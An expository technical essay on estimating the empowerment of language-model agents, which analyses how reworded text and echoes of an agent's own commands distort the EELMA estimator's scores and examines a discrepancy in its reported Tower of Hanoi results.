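# When variation in text is mistaken for control: measuring the empowerment of language agents

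## Empowerment and the difference between a text and the state it describes

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent here is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and picks actions in response, such as a bacterium, a robot or a computer program. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005, in *Empowerment*, while looking for one quantity that could stand in for the many things organisms pursue. Sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person have little in common, except that having more of them gives the agent more options. Empowerment measures these options in bits, without reference to a goal or reward.

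Much of the work since then has dealt with agents in small grids or simulated bodies. Language agents are newer. In these programs, a large language model reads text (a web page, the output of a command, the description of a room) and writes a command in reply. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, present EELMA, which they describe as the first empowerment estimator for such agents. Empowerment is harder to measure in text because the same fact can be worded in many ways, and two replies can differ even when nothing in the world does. Whether such differences count as effects of the agent's actions depends on a choice in the definition of empowerment that rarely mattered for agents on grids.

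### A room with four exits

In an invented example, an agent stands in a room with four exits, each leading to a different room. It types one of four commands, such as "go north", and then receives a line of text, called the *observation*. The *environment state* is the set of facts outside the agent's own workings that its actions may change, which here is just the agent's position. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick commands, and it may involve chance. For now, the agent picks each command with probability 1/4.

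*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. Write A for the action, S' for the environment state that follows, and H for entropy, the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits. Then

I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A).

To an onlooker who has not seen the command, the agent is equally likely to end up in any of four rooms, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the command removes all of it, so the agent has 2 bits of control. If the exits are locked, the agent can still type any of the four commands, but it stays where it is. There is no uncertainty to remove, so its control is 0 bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also from 2005) gives an example with a hundred actions, in which an agent that perceives the same result from every action has no control.

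The second entropy in the formula also matters. Suppose each exit opens onto a chute that drops the agent into one of the four rooms at random, whatever it typed. Its position is now as varied as in the open room, but knowing the command doesn't help the onlooker predict it, so the mutual information is 0. Empowerment therefore requires outcomes that both vary and depend on the action.

### What the agent could do and what it does

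The uniform choice among exits was an assumption. Klyubin and his co-authors do without it by borrowing the notion of *channel capacity* from the theory of communication. They treat the agent as a sender, its actions as the signal and what it later senses as the message received. The capacity of that channel is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the actions can achieve, and this is what they call empowerment:

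empowerment at s = max over p(a) of I(A; outcome | s),

where s is the current state. In their general version A is a sequence of n actions and the outcome comes n steps later.

Taking the maximum removes any dependence on the agent's particular policy, so Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, treat empowerment as a property of the state alone. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Empowerment in the open room is therefore 2 bits whether the agent always goes north or wanders.

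*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information under the policy that the agent actually follows. The term appears in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains an artificial assistant to increase the influence of a human's actions on the future. That paper uses the measure largely for a practical reason, which is that samples of actual behaviour are enough to estimate it, while estimating the maximum would require knowledge of policies that nobody has run. In the open room, an agent that always goes north has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. One that goes north half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other exits has about 1.79 bits, and one that chooses uniformly has the maximum of 2 bits.

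Terminology varies between papers. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the maximum "potential empowerment" and use "effective" for the quantity under given policies. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses "action empowerment" for the information between single actions and later states, where the actions are drawn from the policy that produced the data.

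EELMA aims at the effective kind. Song and colleagues draw a future state S⁺ at a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and average over the states s that the agent visits under its policy π:

E(π) = average over s of I(A; S⁺ | s).

An agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores zero there, even if that action is sensible. Song and colleagues give their agents goals to draw out diverse behaviour, but the estimator does not take those goals as input. A high score therefore reflects the range of behaviour the agent displayed over many runs, which depends partly on what people asked it to do.

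### Why neither quantity is power-seeking

Power-seeking means choosing actions that lead to more power over actions that lead to less, so neither high empowerment nor high effective empowerment is enough to show it. If somebody carries the agent from the locked room into the open one, its empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits without the agent having sought power. Effective empowerment depends on how the agent behaves, but an agent that uses all four exits equally often because four users sent it on four errands still scores the full 2 bits. A better test would let the agent choose between rooms. It could start in a corridor where one door leads to the open room and another to the locked one, and the test would record which door it takes and whether it still takes that door when its errand doesn't call for it.

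People who build empowerment-driven agents separate measuring empowerment from seeking it in their designs. Schneider and colleagues first compute the empowerment of every state, then use those values as rewards in training. Ji and colleagues train one family of policies to estimate how much control a state affords, and a separate policy to go where the estimate is high. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls seeking empowerment "empowerment maximisation".

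The separation is plainest in Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, where an "egoistic" agent picks the action that most increases its own empowerment and an "altruistic" one picks the action that most increases somebody else's. The calculation of empowerment is the same in both cases, so the number by itself cannot reveal what an agent is after. (Research on power-seeking also has a measure of its own, POWER, due to Turner and colleagues, which averages the best value attainable from a state over many reward functions and does not count bits at all.)

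### Sensor or world

In the room example, "outcome" meant the environment state. Klyubin and his co-authors deliberately end their channel at the agent's sensor instead, so for them the outcome is what the agent senses.

Klyubin and colleagues ask when two actions have different results. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different result if the feeling of the moving hand counts. They resolve this by defining what an agent does solely in terms of what it perceives, so how much control it appears to have from a "god's eye view" does not matter. In their other example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, even indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

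Later work also defines empowerment in terms of what the agent can observe. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes it as a measure of both control and the ability to sense that control, so a value of zero means the agent has no influence that it can perceive. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), extends the mathematics to agents that react to what they observe along the way, and still measures influence on future observations.

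A small grid world in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* shows how empowerment depends on what the sensor registers. An agent moves one cell at a time, or stays put, and senses its own absolute position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. If a box that the agent can push is added and the sensor also registers the box's position, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, which corresponds to about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. If the sensor leaves the box out, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box, even though the agent can still push it.

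Song and colleagues note that empowerment was originally defined over sensory observations, but they define it over hidden environment states "to capture the agent's true influence". EELMA's only input is still text, so they try to estimate the state-based quantity from learned numerical representations of that text.

These papers use the letter S for different things. In Klyubin's papers, S is the *sensor* and R is the rest of the system, including the environment. In the paper by Song and colleagues, s is the hidden state and o is the text. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) restates the 2005 definition as the capacity from actions to "the next state", but the 2005 papers define it as the capacity from actions to the sensor. In many experiments this difference is harmless because the sensor reports everything in the world that can change, but it matters when the sensor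 is a stream of prose.

One could object that a language agent's sensor is its text. If different commands produce different text, the agent controls what it senses, and a score computed on the raw text is correct by the original definition, including any part that comes from replies that merely repeat the command. Klyubin and colleagues accept a very similar case. They imagine a creature in a world without light that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes, and they observe that evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

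The objection is right about the definition. But the raw-text score measures how far the agent determines what it will read next, while someone worried about deleted files or altered permissions wants to know how far it determines the state of the environment. If the environment's replies quote every command, the score can be large even when the agent has no control over that state. The original formalism is also compatible with measuring control over the state. Klyubin and colleagues note that one could replace the momentary sensor reading with an arbitrary function of the variables downstream of the action, and their diagram includes the environment among those variables.

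Later researchers have used that freedom. Shah and colleagues give each agent a mathematical "sensor" that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. Ji and colleagues restrict the variables that count, because an agent might otherwise gain empowerment by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". In Crafter, a survival game, they count only the agent's inventory. They leave out health, hunger and thirst because precise control over health would include a skill for getting hurt.

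Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a quantity that an agent could work out from its own sensors and actuators alone, and a state-based score lacks this property. The loss seems small for an evaluator who can inspect the environment directly, but it is larger for one who has only transcripts and must infer the states from the same text whose variation is in question.

### An identity connecting the two scores

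The text-based and state-based scores differ by an amount that one can write down exactly. The derivation below, like the room, is constructed for this purpose and needs only a standard rule of information theory. Let O' be the observation that follows the action, and condition every term on the current state s, which the notation leaves out. The chain rule allows two ways of splitting the information that the action carries about the state and the text taken together:

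I(A; S',O') = I(A;S') + I(A;O'|S')

I(A; S',O') = I(A;O') + I(A;S'|O').

The left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too, and rearranging them gives

**I(A;O') = I(A;S') + I(A;O'|S') − I(A;S'|O').**

The left side is the raw-text score. I(A;S') is *control of the environment*. I(A;O'|S') is the *surface term*, the information the text adds about the action for someone who already knows the resulting state. I(A;S'|O') is *unreported control*, the effect on the state that nobody could recover from the text. Because mutual information is never negative, the surface term can only raise the raw-text score and unreported control can only lower it.

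Suppose the agent is in the locked room and again chooses uniformly among the four commands. If the reply is always "The door does not open," the state and the text are both constant, so every term is 0. Now suppose the reply also quotes the command, as in "You typed 'go north'. The door does not open." There are then four possible replies, and each identifies the command. The raw-text score is 2 bits, as high as in the open room, but all of it comes from the surface term.

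In the silent change, the reply is constant again, but each door handle is wired to its own lamp in a guard's office, out of the agent's sight, so each command lights a different lamp. If the lamps belong to the environment state, the agent has 2 bits of control that the reply doesn't show, and the raw-text score is 0.

| Room and reply | Control of the environment | Surface term | Unreported control | Raw-text score |
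|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open exits, reply names the new room | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Locked exits, fixed reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked exits, reply quotes the command | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Locked exits, hidden lamps, fixed reply | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The terms measure what a reader with full knowledge of how the environment works could infer, so control can count as reported even if the text doesn't state it. If the lamps stay but the reply quotes the command again, the text doesn't mention a lamp, yet anyone who knows the wiring can work out from the command which lamp is on, so unreported control falls to 0. The surface term is also 0, because the lamp already identifies the command and the quotation adds nothing. The raw-text score and the control are both 2 bits.

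A match between the two scores also doesn't prove that the text is a good stand-in for the state. Suppose the office is rewired so that one lamp serves the north and south handles and another serves east and west, and the reply mentions only the colour of the door, which is green for north and east and red for south and west. The agent now controls 1 bit of the environment, and the raw-text score is also 1 bit, but they are different bits. The scores match only because the surface term and the unreported control are 1 bit each and cancel.

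Every entry in these examples depends on what S' includes. If the state excludes the lamps, the silent change scores 0 throughout. If it includes a log file that stores each reply, the quoted command counts as changing the environment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires researchers comparing systems to report the grouping of outcomes behind an empowerment figure and hold it fixed. A language agent's score means little without the same information.

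The identity holds for any one policy, so it applies directly to effective empowerment. It doesn't carry over term by term to channel capacities, because the action distribution that varies the text most may not be the one that varies the state most. The nearest published result for capacities is an inequality that Csaky (2026) proves in a working draft, *Prediction and Empowerment*, for agents that see the world through an imperfect interface. The capacity to control the observation can exceed the capacity to control the state by at most the largest value of H(O'|S'), the uncertainty left in the text once the state is known. It can fall short of the capacity to control the state by at most the largest value of H(S'|O').

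These limits are valid but can be very loose. Suppose the environment picks one of eight phrasings at random for every reply, whatever the agent typed. H(O'|S') is 3 bits, so the inequality allows a discrepancy of up to 3 bits. The surface term is exactly 0, though, because the choice of phrasing carries no information about the command.

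## Paraphrase and formatting that the agent does not choose

The random choice among eight phrasings is an example of *independent paraphrase*, which is variation in wording or layout that, given the environment state, does not depend on the agent's action. Language agents often encounter it, such as when websites rotate their banners, programs print the time, or text games cycle through synonyms to avoid repetition.

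Paraphrase and formatting that the agent does not choose cannot raise the true mutual information between actions and text above the agent's control of its environment. But they can make an estimate from a limited number of transcripts far too high or far too low, depending on where the rewording occurs.

### Why rewording adds no control

With independent paraphrase, the variables form a chain:

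A → S' → O'.

The action affects the state. The state, together with some randomness that has nothing to do with the action, then produces the text. A standard theorem, the *data-processing inequality*, applies to every chain of this kind. A later link cannot carry more information about the action than an earlier link does, so

I(A;O') ≤ I(A;S').

The identity from the previous section gives the same result. Independent paraphrase has a surface term of 0 by definition, so the raw-text score is the agent's control minus any unreported control. In the open room, a reply that identifies the new room gives an onlooker 2 bits about the command, whether it reads "You are in the north room" or "The north room surrounds you". The number of wordings per room does not affect the score, as long as no wording fits two rooms. Vague wordings can only lower it. If the environment answers "You are in a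 room" on a random half of the trials, the raw-text score falls to 1 bit while the agent's control stays at 2 bits.

The phrase "for a given environment state" in the definition matters because a detail can be independent of the action and still reveal it. In another constructed example, a variant of the room with chutes, the exits and rooms are both numbered 0 to 3, and each chute carries the agent a random 0 to 3 places further round the ring from the exit it chose. The final room is then unrelated to the agent's command, so the agent has 0 bits of control. But if the reply mentions both the final room and the length of the slide, which the agent cannot influence, a reader can work out the command. For example, a reader who learns that the agent slid two places and landed in room 3 can subtract and conclude that it chose exit 1. The raw-text score is therefore 2 bits.

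The length of the slide is independent of the command until the reader knows the final room, so it doesn't count as independent paraphrase. An evaluator who wants to dismiss part of the text as formatting has to check that it stays independent of the command once the outcome is known.

### A hundred trials in the locked room

Independent paraphrase cannot raise the true score, so any rise it causes in a reported score is an estimation error. Anyone working from transcripts has to estimate the probabilities in the formula for mutual information. The obvious method, the *counting estimate*, uses observed frequencies as the probabilities and treats each distinct string as a distinct outcome. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) notes that this method can make independent variables look correlated when there are few samples.

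The locked room shows how large the error can get. Suppose an evaluator records 100 trials, 25 for each of the four commands. The door never opens and every reply means the same thing, so the true score is 0 bits.

Suppose first that the environment words its reply differently on every trial. The 100 trials then produce 100 distinct strings, each appearing after exactly one command. Within this sample, the string identifies the command, so the remaining uncertainty about the command is 0 and the counting estimate is log₂ 4 − 0 = 2 bits, the same as for the open room. The evaluator can quickly check whether this estimate is evidence of control by shuffling the replies randomly among the trials. The estimate would still be 2 bits, which shows that it is not.

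Ordinary language easily produces this much variety. A sentence with six slots and four synonyms for each has 4⁶ = 4,096 wordings. A random draw of 100 replies from these contains only about 1.2 matching pairs on average, and the counting estimate stays at about 1.98 bits.

The error shrinks when there are fewer wordings. Suppose the environment draws each reply at random from the same five sentences. Each sentence should follow each command about five times, but by chance one might follow "go north" eight times and "go south" three times. The counting estimate treats this unevenness as a relationship between command and reply. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains the same effect in recordings of neurons, where chance differences between the responses to different stimuli make a neuron look more informative than it is.

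*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the approximate size of the error for large samples. If one variable has r possible values, the other has s, and there are n trials, the counting estimate is too high on average by (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) in natural units, which one divides by ln 2 to get bits. For four commands, five wordings and 100 trials this gives

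(4 − 1)(5 − 1) / (2 × 100 × ln 2) ≈ 0.09 bits.

Two hundred trials would halve it.

Subtracting this amount from every counting estimate works well when there are a few shared wordings, but not when every reply is unique. With unique replies, the formula gives (3 × 99)/(200 × ln 2), or about 2.14 bits, and the corrected score for the locked room is −0.14 bits. This is close to the truth, but only by coincidence. A method that only checks whether strings are identical cannot distinguish the locked room from one where the exits are open and each reply names the new room in a sentence that never recurs. The agent has 2 bits of control in the open room, but the evaluator gets the same counts and correction, and therefore the same score of −0.14 bits.

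*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests such corrections on data from neural networks. It sorts cases by occupancy, a ratio that approaches 1 as repeated outcomes disappear from the sample. Below an occupancy of 0.05, the simple correction averaged 0.114 bits, which was less than the variation between random seeds. Above 0.3, it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, an impossible value. The more elaborate corrections also failed there, but they produced no impossible values that would reveal the failure.

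This is because evidence about a relationship comes from repetition. The 2019 analysis of limited samples depended on how unevenly the low-entropy variable was distributed within those values of the high-entropy variable that occurred at least twice. Here the low-entropy variable is the command and the high-entropy variable is the reply. The evaluator can check whether a reply follows the same command each time only if that reply occurs at least twice.

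### When the starting text varies too

So far, every trial has started from the same observation. In practice an agent visits many situations, and an evaluator who works with raw strings will group the trials by starting observation, compute a score for each group and average the scores.

If the environment also rewords the starting observation every time, each group contains a single trial, with one command and one reply. Nothing varies within a group, so the counting estimate is 0 bits for every group and therefore on average. This is correct for the locked room but wrong for the open room, where the correct value is 2 bits.

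Partial repetition gives an intermediate estimate that is no more meaningful. Suppose each starting string occurs twice. The two trials that share a string score 1 bit if their commands and replies both differ, and 0 bits if their commands are the same. With 25 trials per command and random pairing, the commands differ about 76% of the time, so the average is about 0.76 bits in either room.

| Starting observation | Reply | Counting estimate, locked room (truth: 0 bits) | Counting estimate, open room (truth: 2 bits) |
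|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | One wording per outcome | 0 | 2 |
| Always the same | Five wordings per outcome | about 0.09 | 2 |
| Always the same | Never the same wording twice | 2 | 2 |
| Each wording occurs twice | Never the same wording twice | about 0.76 | about 0.76 |
| Never the same wording twice | Any | 0 | 0 |

Rewording the outcomes raises the counting estimate of empowerment, but rewording the starting points lowers it. Both normally happen if the same environment writes both texts. The downward error then tends to outweigh the upward one once starting strings stop repeating, because a group with one trial scores 0 whatever the reply.

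A step counter alone can make one game state look like many. In their two text games, Song and colleagues begin each observation with the step number, followed by the positions of the pieces. Their reference calculations count game states. Counting strings instead would treat the same position at step 4 and at step 9 as two different starting points, and a 30-step game could split one position into 30 groups.

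Removing the number before counting solves that problem and usually loses nothing. If the evaluator always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the counter advances by the same amount whatever the agent does, so it carries no information about the action. But EELMA looks a random number of steps ahead, so the counter can behave like the length of the slide. Suppose an agent sets a lamp to on or off with equal probability, and the lamp then reverses itself at every step. If the evaluator samples the lamp equally often one step and two steps after the action, the action can't be inferred from the lamp's state alone, but it can be if the counter is included, which raises the score from 0 bits to 1. It may be reasonable to credit the agent with that bit, since it did determine the lamp's state at each moment. In that case, the definition of the state should include the time.

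### How EELMA avoids exact matches

Counting fails because it treats "The door does not open" and "The door stays shut" as if they were as different as any other two strings. A language model can recognise that they mean the same thing, so the simplest approach would be to ask one to estimate empowerment directly. Song and colleagues tried this on their games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, giving it a definition of empowerment and statistics on the observed moves. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times higher than the directly calculated values.

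That comparison overstates the error, because some of the excess must come from two mismatches between the prompt and the reference. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 meant near-deterministic control, while the reference was in bits and well below 1. The prompt also defined empowerment as the maximum over policies, while the reference was effective empowerment. The comparison still shows that one can't simply read such answers as bits.

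EELMA uses the language model only to turn text into numbers that a small trained network can compare.

1. It draws a batch of 256 examples from the transcripts. Each consists of a current observation, the action that followed, and an observation from some random number of steps later in the same run.

2. A pretrained text encoder converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A small trainable network compresses each embedding to 32 numbers.

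3. A further network turns the current observation into a vector, once by itself and once with the embedding of the action added. Another network turns the later observation into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is a score for how well that later observation fits.

4. Training adjusts the networks so that the true later observation scores higher than the later observations of the other examples in the batch. There are two such objectives, one for the scores that use the action and one for the scores that don't, and EELMA trains on their sum.

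5. After training, EELMA subtracts the score without the action from the score with it and averages the difference over the examples.

The training objective in step 4 has the name InfoNCE. With K examples in a batch and f for the score, it maximises the average of

log [ e^f(true future) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(future j)) ].

To do well at this, the network must give high scores to futures that are more likely than usual in the given situation. Write o for the current observation, a for the action and o⁺ for the later observation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two scores approach

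with the action: log [p(o⁺|o,a) / p(o⁺)] + c₁

without the action: log [p(o⁺|o) / p(o⁺)] + c₀,

where c₁ and c₀ are terms that training leaves undetermined. Subtracting them removes p(o⁺), the overall frequency of that text, and gives

log [p(o⁺|o,a) / p(o⁺|o)] + (c₁ − c₀).

The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the later observation, given the current observation. This mutual information is the effective empowerment computed on text.

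In the locked room, a well-trained EELMA should estimate that any sentence about a closed door is equally likely after each command, even if no sentence recurs. It can do this because it relies on approximate similarity between embeddings, whereas counting relies on exact repetition. A sufficiently flexible network could still memorise which sentence followed which command and so recreate the counting error. Testing on transcripts not used in training would expose this.

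Under independent paraphrase, the network can ignore the wording of a later observation because neither the current text nor the action helps to predict it. Nothing in the objective requires the network to discard wording. EELMA still approximates I(A;O⁺|O), which is measured on text. This quantity matches control of the environment only where the text describes the state and the surface term is 0.

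### Why the difference is not a bound

*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) explains that the value of a single InfoNCE objective never exceeds the true mutual information on average, and that the gap closes as the batch grows. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that the estimate also cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for 256 examples.

The difference between two lower bounds is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the subtracted quantity may be too low and the result may then be too high. Suppose the current text and the action together carry 3.0 bits about the future, and the text alone carries 2.8, so the action contributes 0.2 bits. If the two objectives reach 2.9 and 2.5 bits, both are valid lower bounds, but their difference is 0.4 bits, twice the true value. If they reach 2.6 and 2.7, the difference is −0.1.

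EELMA has another source of error because it averages the scores rather than the values of the two objectives. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the best possible score as the log ratio plus an arbitrary function of the input on which the comparison is conditioned. In EELMA, c₁ may therefore vary with the observation and the action, and c₀ with the observation.

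To see what this permits, take a trained network for the locked room and add 1 to every score that involves the command "go north". The top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction both grow by a factor of e, so the objective doesn't change at all. But if the agent goes north on a quarter of the trials, the average score difference rises by 0.25 in natural units, or about 0.36 bits. The training objective has no preference between a network that reports 0 bits for the locked room and one that reports 0.36. (This is an invented case, and it says nothing about how far real training runs drift.)

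Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constants cancel only up to a residual bias. They also report negative values for some actions, including mistyped passwords in a login study, and explain that true empowerment cannot be negative but a lower bound can. This explanation is right about the sign, but it could lead readers to treat an EELMA score as a lower bound and conclude that the agent has at least that much influence. The score is a difference between two bounds, which doesn't support that conclusion. Only a comparison with known answers can show how close EELMA scores are to true empowerment.

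### Rewording two games

Song and colleagues made that comparison in two games whose states they knew exactly. In Gridworld, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing four boxes and can shift any box it is next to. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks of different sizes among three rods and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. Invalid moves change nothing in either game. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, played Gridworld.

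They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, paraphrase the description of each state. For Gridworld, they told it to write a single sentence that was "maximally creative and unique", with new vocabulary each time and the coordinates unchanged. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to mention every disk by number while switching freely among "rod", "peg", "tower" and "post".

The prompt gave the rewriting model the state but not the action, so the new wording was independent paraphrase. The data-processing inequality therefore implies that rewording could lower the true text-based score or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it.

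Song and colleagues then compared counting and EELMA on both the original states and the reworded text. Their reference, which they call ground truth, is the count on original states. This is itself a counting estimate from a finite set of runs. The concern is minor for the Tower of Hanoi, which has only 81 legal arrangements, but larger for Gridworld, which has more than 265,000 even if one treats the boxes as interchangeable. The averages, in bits, were:

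| Method and input | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original states (the reference) | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Counting, reworded text | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, original states | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Rewording lowered the counting estimate by about 92% in Gridworld and 72% in the Tower of Hanoi. The estimate fell because the starting descriptions stopped repeating, so the experiment shows control being undercounted rather than paraphrase being mistaken for control. The smaller drop in the Tower of Hanoi fits this explanation, since a game with 81 arrangements and a limited list of synonyms should produce more repeated sentences, but the averages alone don't prove it.

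An average can also hide errors in both directions. For counting on reworded text, Song and colleagues report an error against the reference of 0.302 bits in Gridworld and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The Gridworld error is more than twice the reference's average. Either the true values differ greatly between states, or the count was too high in some states even though it collapsed overall.

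For EELMA on the same reworded text, the errors were 0.048 and 0.127 bits. In Gridworld, the two sets of results agree. EELMA's average moved only from 0.149 to 0.155 when the wording changed, and the error is small. These averages are about 11% and 16% above the reference of 0.134. Those overshoots are errors too, although a caption describes them as outperforming the reference. For a simple game in which the rewriting model kept the coordinates, this is good evidence that embeddings can make up for a lack of repeated strings.

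### A discrepancy in the Tower of Hanoi

The results for the Tower of Hanoi are harder to accept as they stand. EELMA's average on reworded text is 0.025 bits, which is 0.270 bits below the reference of 0.295, yet the reported error is only 0.127 bits. This would be impossible if the averages and the error covered the same states with the same weights. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so the gap between the averages can be smaller than the mean absolute error or the root-mean-square error, but it cannot be larger than either.

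Different weights could reconcile the averages with the error, but they would have to be very uneven. The averages might count each state as often as the agent visited it, while the error counts every state once. Suppose EELMA were exactly right in 73 of the 81 arrangements and 0.4 bits too low in the other eight. The root-mean-square error over arrangements would then be about 0.126 bits, close to the reported figure. For the average shortfall to reach 0.270 bits, the agent would have to spend about two thirds of its time in those eight arrangements, which seems like a lot for a game in which both the starting arrangement and the goal are random.

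The two figures might also come from different training runs. Or the undetermined constants might explain the discrepancy. They can shift a whole set of estimates up or down, so an error computed after aligning the two sets would be smaller than the raw averages imply. A change in method between versions of the paper is less likely, because the 2025 and 2026 versions give the same text encoder, embedding size and batch size for the two games. The encoder that changed between versions was the one for web pages.

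The choice matters because the two figures lead to opposite conclusions. EELMA handles reworded Hanoi text far better than counting does if judged by the errors (0.127 against 0.438), but worse if judged by the averages, since its 0.025 is further from 0.295 than counting's 0.082 is. Song and colleagues' discussion in the 2026 version is consistent with the averages. They describe EELMA's robustness as partial and say that performance in the Tower of Hanoi degrades substantially. That is the safer reading, and it leaves Gridworld as the only one of the two games in which EELMA clearly copes with paraphrase.

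A plausible cause of the fall is that a general text encoder can easily miss the differences between Hanoi descriptions. "Peg A holds disk 3 and peg B holds disks 2 and 1" has the same words as a sentence with the two pegs swapped, but it describes a different state. Replacing "peg" with "tower" may change the embedding more than swapping the pegs does. The 8-bit ceiling is probably not the cause, because a description of one of 81 arrangements can carry at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits, of information about the game.

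Some of the rewriting was also poor. In one published example, disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 became "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'". In a Gridworld example, the model kept the coordinates of a box at (2, 2), the centre of the board, but described it as in a corner. Where a rewrite loses or alters part of the state, the data-processing inequality no longer guarantees equality, and the true text-based score may be lower than 0.295 bits. EELMA's lower estimate would then be partly correct. To find out how much of the gap this explains, a parser or a careful human reader could recover the arrangement from each rewritten sentence, and the score could be recalculated from counts of the recovered arrangements. If it was close to 0.295 bits, the information survived the rewriting and EELMA failed to extract it.

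## The agent's own output returned in the observation

An *echo* is any part of an observation that repeats the agent's own output or depends on it, whether or not the environment state changed. The locked room's reply "You typed 'go north'. The door does not open." contains one. An echo raises the true mutual information between action and text, so collecting more transcripts does not remove the increase, whereas independent paraphrase can only distort an estimate of that information.

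The checks that detect random variation in wording do not detect an echo of the agent's command. Suppose an evaluator records 100 trials in the locked room, 25 for each command, and every reply quotes the command. The counting estimate is 2 bits. Shuffling the replies among the trials lowers it to about 0.07 bits, because the shuffle breaks a real relationship between commands and replies, and a fresh set of trials gives 2 bits again. An evaluator who relied on these checks would wrongly conclude that the agent controls the room.

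### How much an echo can add

If the observation quotes the whole action, a reader has no uncertainty left about it. With every term conditional on the current state, as before, the raw-text score is

I(A;O') = H(A) − H(A|O') = H(A).

Nothing about the environment remains in this formula. The score is just the entropy of the agent's own behaviour.

The surface term is the part of the raw-text score that control does not account for. Suppose the reply quotes the command and the agent chooses uniformly among the four exits. If all the exits are open, control is 2 bits and the surface term is 0. If only the north and south exits are open, the agent ends up in the north room, in the south room or (half the time) where it started, so control is 1.5 bits and the surface term is 0.5. If all the exits are locked, control is 0 and the surface term is 2 bits. The raw-text score is 2 bits in all three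 cases, so it overstates control most when the agent has the least control.

Four commands also limit the damage to 2 bits, and language agents can write far more than four things. Suppose an agent may send any string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a tool answers each one with "Unknown command" followed by the string. The agent's empowerment, computed on text, is

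20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits,

and the environment never changes. For comparison, the agent that could walk freely for five steps on Klyubin and colleagues' grid had 5.93 bits.

The figure of 312 bits is a maximum over policies. Effective empowerment depends on how much the agent's text varies. It is 20 bits if each token carries 1 bit of uncertainty on average, and 0 if the agent always sends the same string.

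No realistic set of transcripts would yield an estimate of 312 bits. If 100 trials contain 100 different strings, the counting estimate is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A thousand different strings would raise it to about 10 bits. More data brings the estimate closer to the true score, but that score is unrelated to control of the environment.

An observation can echo the agent's output without quoting it. Suppose a tool returns one message for a missing argument, another for a malformed date and another for an unknown function. An agent that makes each mistake equally often gets log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, even though none of these errors changes any records.

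### Where echoes occur and how long they last

Many programs quote a bad command in their error messages, and a shell transcript prints each command above its output. Web forms display what the agent has typed, and a search page often repeats the query above the results. Some agent frameworks add a field containing the previous action. Agents built on chat models commonly receive the whole conversation, including their own messages.

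In some of these cases, whether the text counts as an outcome or an echo depends on the state abstraction. The words in an unsent form are in the browser but not in the shop's database, so they are an outcome if the state includes the browser's contents and merely an echo if it covers only the database.

The agent's own output can also enter through the definition of the state. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's behaviour diverges when it starts twice from the same point. The paper distinguishes the true environment state, such as the contents of a database, from the interaction history, but uses the history as the state in its calculations. Each step adds the agent's latest action and the next observation to that history.

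This suits their purpose, because a language agent's next action depends on its history. But if someone computed empowerment on the same state, every distinct action would lead to a distinct state, and the score would again be H(A). The surface term would be 0 because the state contains the action, so the identity that separates echoes from control would count the echo as control.

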